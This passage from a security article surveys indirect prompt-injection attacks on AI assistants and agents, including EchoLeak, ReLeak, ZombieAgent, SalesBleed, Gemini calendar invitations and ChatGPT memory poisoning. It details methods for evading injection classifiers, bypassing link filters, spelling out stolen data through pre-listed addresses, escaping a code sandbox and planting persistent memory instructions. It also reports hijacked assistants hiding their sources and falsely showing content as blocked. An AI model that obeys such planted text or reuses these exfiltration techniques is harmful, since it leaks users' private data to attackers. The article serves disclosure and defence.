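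Many such systems search by meaning. A program called an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The software cuts long documents into chunks and stores one vector for each. When a question comes in, it computes the question's vector q and compares it with each chunk's vector d by cosine similarity:

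cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The chunks with the highest scores go to the model. The score does not depend on who wrote a chunk, so a stranger's email can outrank a colleague's if its subject is closer to the question.

An attacker therefore wants the planted text to resemble what the victim will ask about. The security firm HiddenLayer explained in SC Media's *Google Gemini bugs enable prompt leaks, injection via Workspace plugin* that someone who knew a user was planning a trip could name a document "Travel itinerary" to improve the odds. Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, looked for a way to match many questions at once, which Ravia (2025) calls "RAG spraying" in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. The attacker sends many emails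 on different subjects, or one very long email that the software will cut into many chunks. Each email or chunk contains the hostile instructions. If a single chunk came up for 2% of an employee's questions, twenty chunks on unrelated subjects could come up for as many as 40%.

The Aim team first considered making copies of a text that a language model would read the same way but an embedding model would treat as different, by adding random characters or swapping letters for symbols. In a test on one of OpenAI's embedding models, these changes lowered the similarity between a text and its altered copy to as low as 0.7, less than the similarity between the phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". But Microsoft does not publish how Copilot's search works, so the team could not tell which copies would match the widest range of questions. It instead used a cruder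 method, a long email that repeated the same instructions under headings such as staff onboarding, questions for the HR department and leave of absence. Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on various topics. Ravia does not say how often this worked.

One planted text can reach everyone who searches the same collection. In Slack, the workplace chat service, any member of a company's workspace can find a message in a public channel. Through web search, a planted page can reach anyone who asks about its subject. Tenable's researchers built several websites on obscure topics, including one about their own team, which they called the LLM Ninjas, and waited for search engines to index them. Bing was unlikely to index a page that held only an injection, so the site showed the instructions only to the browser that OpenAI's model uses, which the researchers identified by its request headers.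 When they asked ChatGPT about the LLM Ninjas, it found the site and gave the answer they had planted. Tenable chose an unusual name to narrow the results, so the test does not show how easily an attacker could rank at the top of the results for a common question.

### Four disclosures

The four cases below all begin with text the assistant read on the user's behalf. Slack AI answers questions about a company's Slack messages. Rovo is an agent from Atlassian, whose products Jira and Confluence hold companies' task lists and internal documents.

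| | Google Bard, 2023 | Slack AI, 2024 | Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak), 2025 | Atlassian Rovo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by | Johann Rehberger, Joseph Thacker and Kai Greshake | PromptArmor | Aim Security | PromptArmor |
| Entry point | Shared Google Doc | Message in a public channel | Email from outside the company | Uploaded file |
| Data at risk | The user's conversation with Bard | Anything in the user's private channels | Anything in Copilot's context, including mail, files and chats | Jira tickets, Confluence documents and data from connectors |
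| Way out | Image address on Google's own domain | Link with the secret in its address | Image address that a Teams service fetched | Rovo's own tool for opening web addresses |
| Clicks on attacker's content | None, once the user brings the document into the chat | One | None | None, once the user uploads the file |
| Vendor's reply | Confirmed a fix after one month | Called the behaviour intended, then patched it on the day of publication | Fixed it on its servers within about five months | Thanked the finders; no fix after more than two months |

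Google had just connected Bard to Gmail, Drive and Docs when Rehberger, working with Greshake and the bug hunter Joseph Thacker, began testing it. Rehberger first asked Bard to summarise some old YouTube videos that contained instructions, and Bard obeyed them. The team then wrote a Google Doc, posing as a notice from a legal department, that told Bard to copy the first 20 words of the conversation into an image address. According to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*, this took ten attempts, and the document had to include worked examples of the copying, which earlier chatbots had not needed. The image address pointed to a small program on Google's own domain, which saved the data it received to another Google Doc.

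Rehberger reported the attack on 19 September 2023. A month later, ahead of a conference talk, Rehberger asked for an update, and Google confirmed that it had fixed the flaw. Bard still displayed images and its list of permitted hosts had not changed, so Rehberger guessed that Google now filtered data out of the image addresses. The demonstration took only the conversation, although Bard could read the user's mail and files by then. In January 2026, an attack on the email assistant Superhuman AI took more, also through a permitted Google domain, by submitting text to a Google Form. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, one hostile email made the assistant send out the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical ones. Willison credits Superhuman with treating this as a high-priority incident and fixing it.

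The Slack attack required an account in the victim's workspace. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* gives the example of a developer who has stored an API key, a password for programs, in a private channel that nobody else can read. The attacker opens a public channel with no other members and posts a message that reads like the answer to a request for the key. It tells the model to report a loading error and offer a link for logging in again, with the key added to the link's address. When the developer asks Slack AI for the key, the search returns both the private message and the attacker's, and the model writes the link. Clicking it sends the key to the attacker.

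The answer cited only the private channel as its source. The attacker's message did not appear on the first page of Slack's ordinary search results, so the developer would have had little chance of tracing the theft.

PromptArmor reported this on 14 August 2024. Slack answered on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient and that any member can search public channels, which was "intended behavior". That rule explains why the developer's search found the attacker's message, but not why that message should be able to control what happens to a secret from a private channel. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch that day. Slack (2024) said that the attack required "very limited and specific circumstances" and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. The victim did have to ask for the secret and then click. But PromptArmor expected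 the attack to become possible in more circumstances, because Slack AI had also begun to read uploaded files on 14 August. An employee might upload a PDF from the web with instructions hidden in white text, and the attacker would then need no account. PromptArmor had finished its tests before that change and did not try this.

EchoLeak needed neither an account nor a click. Only a company's own staff can put questions to Copilot, but Copilot read mail from anyone. Ravia's team at Aim had to get past four safeguards:

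1. Microsoft ran incoming text through classifiers, models trained to recognise prompt injection. The team worded its instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifiers let the email through.
2. Copilot deleted links and images with outside addresses from its answers. Markdown has more than one way to write an address, however, and the filter missed the less common ones.
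3. A content security policy limited the hosts from which the browser would load images. The team searched the permitted hosts for one that would pass a request on. A SharePoint service did so, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Microsoft Teams service did so without any conditions.
4. Copilot normally names its sources. The email told its "recipient" never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out.

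Copilot's policy had more than 25 entries, while Bing Chat's had four. Many of Copilot's entries covered groups of related addresses, and an attacker needed only one poorly secured service among them.

The email also told Copilot to pick out the most sensitive item in its context and put it in the image address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source directs the model to trusted data without the user's consent. It is a case of David C's confused deputy. Ravia wants a separate name for it because naming stack overflows, one kind of memory error, helped engineers design a specific defence against them. Aim sold a defence against scope violations, so it had a commercial reason to promote the term, but the diagnosis is sound. It is very hard to recognise an attack from the wording of an ordinary-looking email, but an outsider's request for company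 secrets is suspicious however it is phrased.

Ravia also calls EchoLeak the first zero-click AI vulnerability, though that depends on how "zero-click" is defined. Rehberger had already used the term for the Bard image leak, because the browser loaded the image automatically. But Bard's user had to bring the hostile document into the chat, while an EchoLeak victim could ask Copilot about annual leave without knowing that the email existed. The victim still had to ask something that would lead Copilot to retrieve the email.

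Aim reported the flaw in January 2025 and published on 11 June, after Microsoft had rolled out the fix (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. Microsoft's entry in the CVE catalogue, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes an "Ai command injection", almost the term McHugh had used in Preamble's patent application three years earlier.

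Rovo had a simpler weakness, described in PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*. A user uploads a guide to managing a task backlog, found online, and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Hidden text in the guide makes Rovo collect tickets and Confluence documents, add their contents to a web address on the attacker's site, and open that address with its browsing tool. Rovo did not ask for approval, and it did not check addresses that the agent had composed itself, which OpenAI's rule of January 2026 blocks. The attack worked even if a company switched off web search for all its staff, because that setting did not disable the tool for opening pages. A user who came back to the chat later would see sensible suggestions for the tickets and no sign of the theft.

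PromptArmor used an uploaded file, but notes that a customer's support ticket or material from a connector could carry the same instructions. Tickets would be the more worrying entry point, since companies invite strangers to file them. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May 2026. Atlassian thanked it and assigned a case number, but then did not answer several follow-ups. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published more than two months later.

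### Instructions that stay behind

To keep stealing data after the victim closes the chat, an attacker has to store the instruction somewhere the assistant will read it again. Security teams call this persistence. Rehberger demonstrated it soon after OpenAI added Custom Instructions to ChatGPT in 2023, a setting for standing requests that ChatGPT attaches to every exchange. The planted instruction told ChatGPT to end each reply with an image whose address contained a short summary of the user's message and the answer, so a summary of every later exchange went to the attacker's server. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* compares this to a familiar trick in which attackers who break into an email system set up a rule that keeps forwarding them the victim's mail.

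The demonstration showed what a planted instruction in the settings could do, but not how an outsider could put it there. ChatGPT's memory feature, which is on by default, later supplied a way. ChatGPT saves notes about the user, either on request or automatically when a detail seems important, and adds them to the system prompt of later chats. If a web page can get ChatGPT to save a note, words from the page end up beside OpenAI's own instructions.

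Tenable found such a path in 2025, though OpenAI had built a defense against it. When ChatGPT opens a web page, a separate model, which Tenable calls SearchGPT, reads it. That model cannot see the user's memories or earlier messages. To confirm this, the researchers stored a memory asking for emojis in every answer, and SearchGPT's answers had none. A hostile page could easily take over SearchGPT but could not steal memories or earlier messages from it.

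Tenable reported seven flaws and techniques, and combined them to get around the barrier. Three are ways in: the blog comment, the poisoned search result and a link to ChatGPT's own website that carries a question, which ChatGPT submits as soon as the page opens. A fourth is the way out through Bing's redirect links, with one indexed page for each letter of the alphabet. The remaining three connect the two ends:

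- **Conversation injection.** The hostile page makes SearchGPT finish its summary with instructions addressed to ChatGPT. ChatGPT rereads the whole conversation before each reply, finds the instructions in what looks like its own earlier answer, and follows them.
- **Hiding.** The user would normally notice such a summary. But ChatGPT's website did not display text placed on the opening line of a code block after the first word, while the model still read it.
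- **Memory injection.** SearchGPT's output can also get ChatGPT to save a new memory, such as a wish that every response should include the leaking images.

In the full demonstration, the user asks for a summary of a blog post and sees a normal one. When the user sends a follow-up message, ChatGPT starts to leak private information, and with the memory in place, it does so in every later conversation. Separating the two models kept private data away from the hostile page, but the barrier failed because ChatGPT, which held the data, treated SearchGPT's output as trustworthy even though a stranger could write part of it.

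Tenable did most of this work on GPT-4o and confirmed that several of the attacks still worked on GPT-5. It reported the flaws to OpenAI and worked with the company to fix some of them. The findings do not include success rates, so they show that each step is possible but not how often a real attacker would complete all of them.

Memory also increases how much an attacker can steal when an assistant reads a poisoned text once. In 2023 an attacker could take the current conversation and whatever followed, but Rehberger's later attack through Azure storage also reached old chats. According to Embrace The Red, the same unfixed leak grows more severe with each feature of this kind.

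Microsoft's Copilot had a similar weakness. The security firm Varonis found that when Copilot summarised a web page, the page could write instructions into Copilot's permanent memory for that user. The instructions remained even after the user changed passwords, ended all sessions and re-enrolled their devices, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Those are the usual steps for expelling an intruder from an account, and they fail here because the intruder never logged in. Varonis told Microsoft about the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in mid-August 2026. Varonis found no sign that anyone had used it.

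### From EchoLeak to ReLeak

Aim's research team joined Cato Networks when Cato bought Aim in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three new zero-click chains in Microsoft 365 Copilot. As in EchoLeak, an outside email that the victim never opened entered Copilot's context when the victim asked an ordinary question. The email again passed Microsoft's classifiers, and Copilot again fetched confidential material using the victim's permissions. Companies often respond to such risks by tightening those permissions. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft Through Emails* (Tamilselvan, 2026) points out that this only narrows what Copilot can find, since an employee's right to read a document does not include a right to send it outside the company.

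The three chains differed in how the data left:

- **Images.** The browser's policy blocked pictures from unknown hosts, but a trusted Microsoft service made its own request to the outside address. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, identifies it as part of Bing. Cato's server logged confidential text from an internal email.
- **Generated files.** Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with the stolen data in its address. Between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, a request for that link arrived at Cato's server, although nobody had opened the file. The timing and the request headers suggested an automatic scanner that checks links.
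- **Code.** Copilot can write and run programs in a sandbox, a closed environment that Microsoft's documentation describes as having no traffic in or out. The sandbox relied partly on settings that told programs to send their traffic through an intermediary. Cato's code cleared those settings and connected to an outside server directly.

The image chain nearly repeats EchoLeak, with a Bing service in place of the Teams one. In both, the policy governed what the browser could request, but a Microsoft server made the request that leaked the data. The file and code chains relied on Copilot abilities that EchoLeak had not used, and no browser policy could have stopped either. Copilot had also leaked data in other ways in the meantime. In June 2026, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described a Varonis attack on the enterprise version that could take emails, meeting details and login codes after a single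 click.

Cato reported the ReLeak chains between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft patched the code chain on 17 September, the file chain on 11 November and the image chain on 15 November, all on its own servers. It rated the code flaw critical, with a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. Cato knew of no customers affected by any of the attacks. Faisal reports that Cato judged "too little progress has been made" in the year and a half since EchoLeak. Microsoft had closed the path EchoLeak used, but an email from a stranger could still give Copilot instructions. Copilot also had more ways to send data out by then, so each new chain required a separate repair in a different part of Microsoft's systems.

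## Connected tools: from leaked text to unwanted actions

In most of the attacks so far, a hijacked assistant gave away something it had read. An assistant with connectors can also send mail, cancel a meeting, edit a customer's record or open a smart window, using permissions the user granted when setting up the connector. An attacker who takes over the assistant can use those permissions without learning a password.

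### A request the user never made

Web developers already knew a version of this problem, called cross-site request forgery. When a customer logs in to a bank's website, the bank gives the browser a cookie, a short piece of data that identifies the login. The browser sends the cookie with each request to the bank, even if a page on another site caused the request. A hostile page can therefore contain a hidden form that orders a transfer and a script that submits it. Because the request includes the cookie, the bank treats it as the customer's own and transfers the money.

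Banks can prevent this by putting a secret random value in each of their forms and refusing any order that arrives without it. The hostile page cannot copy the value, because browsers do not let one site's page read another's. Many browsers now also leave cookies out of most requests that begin on another site.

In May 2023 Rehberger found the same pattern in ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Plugins*, the post that demonstrated the image leak through a plugin, also describes a web page whose text made ChatGPT search for flights with the Expedia plugin, though the user had not asked for any. Rehberger proposed the name "Cross Plugin Request Forgery" for this attack.

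| | Cross-site request forgery | Cross-plugin request forgery |
|---|---|---|
| What holds the user's permissions | The browser, through a login cookie | ChatGPT, through the access the user gave each plugin |
| Where the attacker's material is | A web page the user visits | Text that one plugin fetches |
| The forged request | A form that the browser submits | A call that the model makes to another plugin |
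| Who carries it out | The bank | Expedia, or any other connected service |
| Can the attacker use the reply? | Normally not | Yes, because the model reads it |
| Usual defence | A secret value in the bank's own forms | Asking the user to confirm |

A hostile web page normally cannot read the bank's reply to a forged order. With plugins, the reply goes to the model, which is already following the attacker's text, so one forged request can fetch data and the next can send it away. The secret value does not protect plugins either. It works on the web because the browser keeps sites apart, but ChatGPT reads everything in one context and the same model writes every call, so it could add the secret to a forged call as well as a genuine one. The check therefore has to happen outside the model, and the obvious one is to ask the user.

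### Plugins that acted without asking

Rehberger soon built an attack more harmful than a flight search. *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* (Willison, 2023) describes it as the first working demonstration Willison had seen of private data theft through plugins. The user had two plugins switched on: WebPilot, which reads web pages, and Zapier, which connects to services such as Gmail. When the user asked ChatGPT to open a page, text on the page made ChatGPT fetch the latest email through Zapier, summarise it in 20 words, encode the summary and add it to a web address, which WebPilot then opened. ChatGPT did not ask for permission, but it announced the steps in the chat as it took them, so an attentive user could have watched the theft.

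Zapier fixed the problem quickly. In *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery?*, a question on OpenAI's forum, the plugin developer Saif wrote that users had to approve each request on Zapier's website. Saif thought this made the product worse to use and asked whether other developers had found a compromise. Many other plugins still acted without user approval.

One of these was Chat with Code, which let ChatGPT work on a user's GitHub account. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* shows that a hostile web page could use it to create repositories (project folders), steal private code, and make all of a user's private repositories public. Once the repositories are public, anyone can read the code on GitHub, so the attacker needs no image or link to carry the data out.

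Shortly afterwards, a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had posted an issue on GitHub "by itself" while the Chat with Code plugin was switched on, apparently by accident and without any attacker. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, the subject reached the front page of the programmers' forum Hacker News, and OpenAI removed the plugin a few hours later. Its developer then had to make it require confirmation before posting or deleting anything. In the same post, Rehberger describes the flaw as common among plugins that used OAuth, a standard that lets users authorize one service to act on their account at another without sharing their password.

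By September 2023 OpenAI's store rules forbade plugins from acting without confirmation, but Rehberger reported on his blog, Embrace The Red, that OpenAI did not enforce the rules consistently. He wanted OpenAI to build the confirmation into ChatGPT. That seems right, because the fault lay in how ChatGPT combined plugins, and a plugin's developer could not know which others the user had switched on.

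### Authorisation errors that need no hostile text

Salt Labs, Salt Security's research team, found other flaws in the same plugin system that did not depend on what the model read. SC Media's *ChatGPT 0 click plugin exploit risked leak of private GitHub repos* describes one in AskTheCode, another plugin for GitHub. Its sign-in issued an access token, which grants access to an account, for any member ID in a request, without checking that the request came from that member. An attacker who entered a victim's ID got the victim's token and could read the victim's private code from the attacker's own ChatGPT account.

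Another flaw was a standard case of cross-site request forgery. OAuth sign-ins should include a random value that ties the end of the process to the person who began it, but TechTarget reports that OpenAI's first version used a value an attacker could have guessed. An attacker could start installing their own plugin and send the final link to a victim, who would install the plugin by clicking it. OpenAI has since fixed this.

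A programmer can permanently fix such errors by adding the missing check. In the Zapier theft, however, every check passed. The user had connected Gmail, the token was valid and the request was correctly formed. The only problem was that the idea for the request had not come from the user, and nothing in the request recorded that.

### The lethal trifecta, one leg at a time

Other kinds of connector replaced plugins, and by 2025 many assistants used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server lists the tools a service provides, and any assistant that supports the standard can call them. Users can combine servers from different makers.

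Willison wrote the June 2025 post on the lethal trifecta largely to warn these users, and advises removing one of its three parts: private data, untrusted text or a way to send data out. This advice is easy to test on the Zapier theft and on an attack against GitHub's own MCP server.

In the Zapier case, removing the mailbox protects the email, although the web page could still steal whatever the user had typed earlier in the chat. Removing the hostile page stops this attack, but anyone can write to a mailbox, so an attacker could send the same instructions by email. Removing WebPilot closes the route that Rehberger used, but data could still leave through images, which ChatGPT at that time loaded from any address, or through a plugin that sends email. A user who had switched off WebPilot would have felt safe, even though Zapier alone could still read private email, bring in an attacker's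 instructions and send data out.

GitHub's MCP server also had all three. It can read the user's private repositories and issues, the reports that anyone can file on a public project. It can also create pull requests, which are proposed code changes that everyone can see when the project is public. An attacker files an issue containing instructions, the user asks the agent to look through the issues, and the agent puts private material into a public pull request.

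A user can protect private data by giving the agent a token that covers only the public project. The attacker can still make the agent open an unwanted pull request, but it won't contain private data. Letting the agent read only colleagues' issues would also work, but then it couldn't sort bug reports from strangers. A read-only token blocks the pull request, but the attacker could steal data again if the user connects another tool that opens web addresses. Limiting the token to the public project seems the best choice, because it works whatever other tools the user connects, as long as they don't bring in private data.

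The problem with MCP therefore differs from the errors at AskTheCode. Each server may check its tokens correctly and do only what its maker intended, and the danger comes from the user's choice to combine them. Willison points out that vendors promptly fixed almost all the earlier leaks, usually by blocking the route the data took out, but that they cannot do this for tools users combine themselves. OpenAI could remove Chat with Code from its store, whereas nobody has the same power over a set of servers that a user has connected.

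Willison also distrusts products that promise to detect attacks, many of which advertise that they catch 95%. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 50 different emails would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. Attempts are not independent, since a filter that stops one wording will probably stop similar ones, but an attacker can also test wordings in advance.

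The trifecta describes the conditions for data theft. An assistant that has no private data and cannot send anything out can still do damage if it reads a stranger's text and controls something important. The Expedia search needed only a web page and a tool, and so did an attack on people's homes.

### Invitations that opened the windows

In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), Ben Nassi of Tel Aviv University, Stav Cohen of the Technion, and Or Yair of the security firm SafeBreach describe how they attacked Google's Gemini through the titles of calendar invitations. The attacker invites the victim to a meeting and writes instructions for Gemini in the title. Depending on the victim's settings, Google Calendar may add the meeting before the victim has responded. The attack begins when the victim asks Gemini about that week's events.

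Gemini divides its work among several agents. An orchestrator model plans the task and calls other agents for the calendar, mail, files or smart home devices. Google had tried to prevent hijacking by letting only the orchestrator start other agents and by keeping each agent's working context private. But the calendar agent has to report its results to the orchestrator, and those results include meeting titles. Text that an attacker put in a title therefore reached the orchestrator, which could call all the other agents.

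The text told Gemini to wait until the user said something ordinary, such as "thanks". When the user thanked Gemini for reading out the week's events, Gemini opened the windows. In other versions it switched on the boiler or the lights, deleted a meeting, or read out abuse along with a false medical diagnosis. On Android phones, Gemini could also start other apps. The team made it open Zoom, stream the user's video to the attacker's meeting, and open a web address on the attacker's server.

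The paper presents 14 scenarios and scores the risk of each using a method from car security. It rates how easy an attack is on six scales from 0 to 3 and takes the average. The window attack gets 3 for equipment (a laptop), 2 for skill, 3 for timing, 2 for prior knowledge (the victim's email address), 3 for preparation (less than a day) and 2 for what the user has to do. The average is 2.5, and a score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". Since an open window could also let someone photograph the user at home, the paper rates the harm as critical, and the overall risk too.

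Nassi and colleagues conclude that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. However, their likelihood score measures how little an attacker needs, not how often the instructions work, how many people have windows that Gemini can open, or how many burglars would try this. The demonstrations are much stronger evidence than the percentage. They show that someone without training in machine learning could do all this by sending an invitation.

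The team reported the techniques to Google on 22 February 2025. Google thanked them in a statement and described the techniques as "theoretical", although the team had sent it videos of the techniques working on the team's own accounts. Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers to detect hostile text. Nassi and colleagues estimate that such defences reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

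### ZombieAgent and ChatGPT's connectors

In September 2025 Zvika Babo of the security company Radware reported an attack on ChatGPT's connectors, which by then included Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive, GitHub and Teams. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published on 8 January 2026, points out that any of these can be both a source of data and a way in for an attacker. The attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions, for example in white text on a white background. When the user next asks ChatGPT to do something with Gmail, ChatGPT reads the inbox, finds the instructions and sends out private data by opening links.

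OpenAI's servers opened those links, so the theft did not pass through the user's browser or the employer's network, where a security team might have seen it. It was also over before the user saw ChatGPT's answer.

OpenAI had tried to prevent this by forbidding ChatGPT to change the addresses it opened. Babo's email therefore supplied ready-made addresses, one for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT used them to spell out the data, as it had with Rehberger's images in 2023. To keep the characters in order, Babo gave each position its own set of 36 addresses, so 360 are enough for ten characters, excluding spaces. Radware reports that an improved version worked every time, and Bugcrowd, the company that receives such reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack within days.

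Babo also found a way to make the attack permanent. OpenAI did not let ChatGPT use its memory in a chat where it had already used a connector, presumably to stop a hostile email from planting a lasting instruction. But ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use a connector afterwards. Babo used a hostile file, which the user had to share with ChatGPT once, to save two rules in its memory. Whenever the user sent a message, ChatGPT was to read the attacker's email and follow the instructions in it. It was also to store any sensitive information the user mentioned. The attacker could then change the instructions by sending another email.

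The same access let the attack spread. ChatGPT could collect addresses from the inbox and pass them to the attacker's server, which would send each person the same email. Greshake and colleagues had shown something similar in their test application in 2023, and Babo did it in a product with hundreds of millions of users. Babo also had ChatGPT alter a user's stored medical history, which could lead it to give harmful advice later. Blocking links would not stop this second attack, because it doesn't need to send data to the attacker.

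OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025. The address rule it published the following month would also block Babo's links, unless OpenAI's crawler had already seen them.

### Forged clicks and poisoned logs

Four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. Constantin (2026) argues in *AI agent security* that all four exploited the same underlying flaw. One attack used poisoned memory, much like Tenable's and Radware's attacks on ChatGPT. The first attack Constantin describes was of a different kind and targeted Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant.

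Claude for Chrome had nine built-in tasks that the user could start with a click, and these could read Gmail, Google Docs and the user's calendar. Manifold Security found that the assistant checked for a click but not whether a person had made it, so another browser extension could forge one with six lines of code. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had switched on a mode that let Claude act without asking.

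This is an old kind of authorisation error. No hostile text reaches the model, and the victim must have installed a malicious extension. Browsers already mark whether a click came from a user or a program, so Anthropic could fix the error with a simple check. Constantin is right that in all these cases someone else uses access that the user gave to an agent, but programmers have no comparable check for forged instructions.

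On 24 July, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* that one phishing link could let an attacker hijack the tool companies use to build their own ChatGPT agents and create malicious ones.

In August the security firm Tenet showed that a request blocked by a firewall could still deliver an attacker's instructions to an AI agent (Churchill, 2026, *The firewall blocked the attack*). The attacker sends a company's website a request with instructions in one of its headers. The firewall blocks the request and, as firewalls do, copies it into a log. When an AI agent later reads the log to review the day's traffic, it follows the instructions. In the demonstration, the agent had access to the company's account at Cloudflare, which manages web addresses for many firms. It changed the company's records there so that web visitors and email went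 where the attacker wanted.

One leading coding agent followed the planted instructions in nine out of ten attempts. Tenet found 48 organisations with exactly this arrangement, six of them in the Fortune 500. According to Coker (2026), in *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access*, Tenet also said that half of the Fortune 500 were vulnerable, a claim that must rest on a much looser test than the six confirmed cases. Churchill suggests letting the agent propose such a change and having a person approve it. This is the same as Zapier's confirmation step, and it suits this case better than most because companies seldom change these records, so approval requests would be rare.

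### SalesBleed and leaks through domain name lookups

The business software company Salesforce had several warnings before the SalesBleed attack. In 2025, Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, planted records that looked like ordinary support cases in a customer database. According to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, a sales employee only had to ask Salesforce's assistant Einstein about the latest cases for it to reroute the company's customer contacts through the attacker's domain.

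That September, Sasi Levi and the firm Noma Security reported ForcedLeak, an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. It used Web-to-Lead, a standard Salesforce form through which visitors to a company's website can send an enquiry. Salesforce stores the enquiry as a "lead", a possible customer, so a stranger can write directly into the company's database. Willison (2025), in *ForcedLeak*, describes how instructions in a lead made Agentforce put customers' email addresses into the web address of an image. Salesforce allowed images only from listed domains, but one of these had expired, and the researchers registered it. Salesforce then stopped Agentforce from sending output to untrusted web addresses, a fix that TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* dates to 8 September 2025. In April 2026, OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to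 Data Leaks* (2026) recorded that Capsule Security had also used public forms to get data out of Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Both companies issued patches.

Zenity published SalesBleed on 24 September 2026. The hostile text again came in through Web-to-Lead and stayed in the database until an employee asked Agentforce to process the lead. Zenity's test agent could also read the company's accounts, so it collected company names and deal sizes. Antipov (2026) explains in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* that Salesforce's filter for untrusted addresses misread certain domain endings and sequences of characters. Agentforce could show the employee a message that it had blocked the content when the data had already left.

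Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that the data left through domain name lookups. Before a program can contact a server by name, it has to ask the domain name system, the internet's directory, for the server's numerical address. If no nearby directory server has the address, the request goes to a server that the domain's owner controls. An attacker who owns example.com can therefore have stolen text included in the name being looked up, as in acme-500k.example.com, and read it from the request, even if a firewall blocks the connection that would follow.

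A full domain name can have at most 253 characters, with no more than 63 between dots. If it ends in example.com, 238 characters remain for data. Domain names ignore case, so an attacker would typically encode the data with 32 symbols, which carry five bits each. Each lookup can therefore carry 1,190 bits, or just under 150 bytes, enough for a company's name, the size of a deal and an email address.

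Antipov describes ordinary web requests instead. In one version the browser loaded an image, and in the other Slack fetched a link to make a preview. These accounts are compatible if the stolen data was in the server name, because both requests begin by looking up that name. That would also help explain why the notice about blocked content came too late.

In SalesBleed, Agentforce could also reply in Slack discussions without asking the employee or clearly showing who had started the message. A stranger could therefore fill in a web form and get a phishing message posted inside the company under a trusted agent's name. The lead stayed in the database, so any later question about it could trigger the instructions again.

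Zenity reported the flaws on 1 June. Salesforce repaired the address filter in mid-August and soon afterwards began to show who was behind a Slack message. By 21 September, Zenity had confirmed the last repair, which makes Agentforce ask the user before posting in Slack. The flaws have no CVE, and public sources show no sign that criminals used them, according to *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026).

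## Coding agents and the Month of AI Bugs

Tenet's attack could reroute a company's email because the agent that read its logs also had access to its Cloudflare account. Coding agents often have more access than that. A coding agent reads and edits the files in a programmer's software project and runs commands to test the result. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, such as downloaded code, bug reports on a public project and web pages it looks up. It also works with the programmer's permissions and can usually access the programmer's API keys.

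An attacker who takes over such an agent can make it run a program. Security researchers call this remote code execution and rank it among the most serious kinds of flaw, because the program can do whatever the programmer can, such as copy private code, read passwords or install software that restarts every morning. An outsider used to need an error in how software handled its input, but with a coding agent, a sentence in a comment could be enough.

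In 2025 a hacker planted a prompt in the official extension that adds Amazon's coding assistant, Q, to the editor VS Code. The prompt told Q to wipe users' files and disrupt their accounts at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to Fortune (2025), the altered version passed Amazon's checks and stayed available for two days. The hacker reportedly wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater", not to carry out the attack.

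Vendors mainly rely on having the agent ask the programmer before it does anything risky. Confirming every command would be tedious, so most agents run some commands without asking. In *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits describes how it turned such pre-approved commands into remote code execution in three popular agents, which it could not yet name. 0DIN found that asking too often is also a problem, because repeated requests in the code editor Cursor push users to approve a whole class of commands, after which nearly anything can run.

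### Twenty-nine posts in August

Rehberger spent much of 2025 testing these agents, and in August published the results almost daily as the Month of AI Bugs. Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) gives its aims as making people aware of the risks and pressing vendors who had not responded. The format goes back to July 2006, when H. D. Moore published a web browser flaw every day for a month. Others followed with months of Apple and PHP bugs.

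Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts. They cover twelve coding agents: Codex, Cursor, Amp, Devin, OpenHands, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Google's Jules, Amazon Q, Windsurf, Kiro and Cline. Others deal with ChatGPT, the general-purpose agent Manus, research agents and an MCP server from Anthropic that gives assistants access to files. By main result, the posts divide roughly like this:

| Main result | Posts | Example |
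|---|---|---|
| Private data leaks | 11 | Cursor sent out a programmer's API keys |
| The attacker runs commands or gets into the machine | 10 | Devin installed remote-control software |
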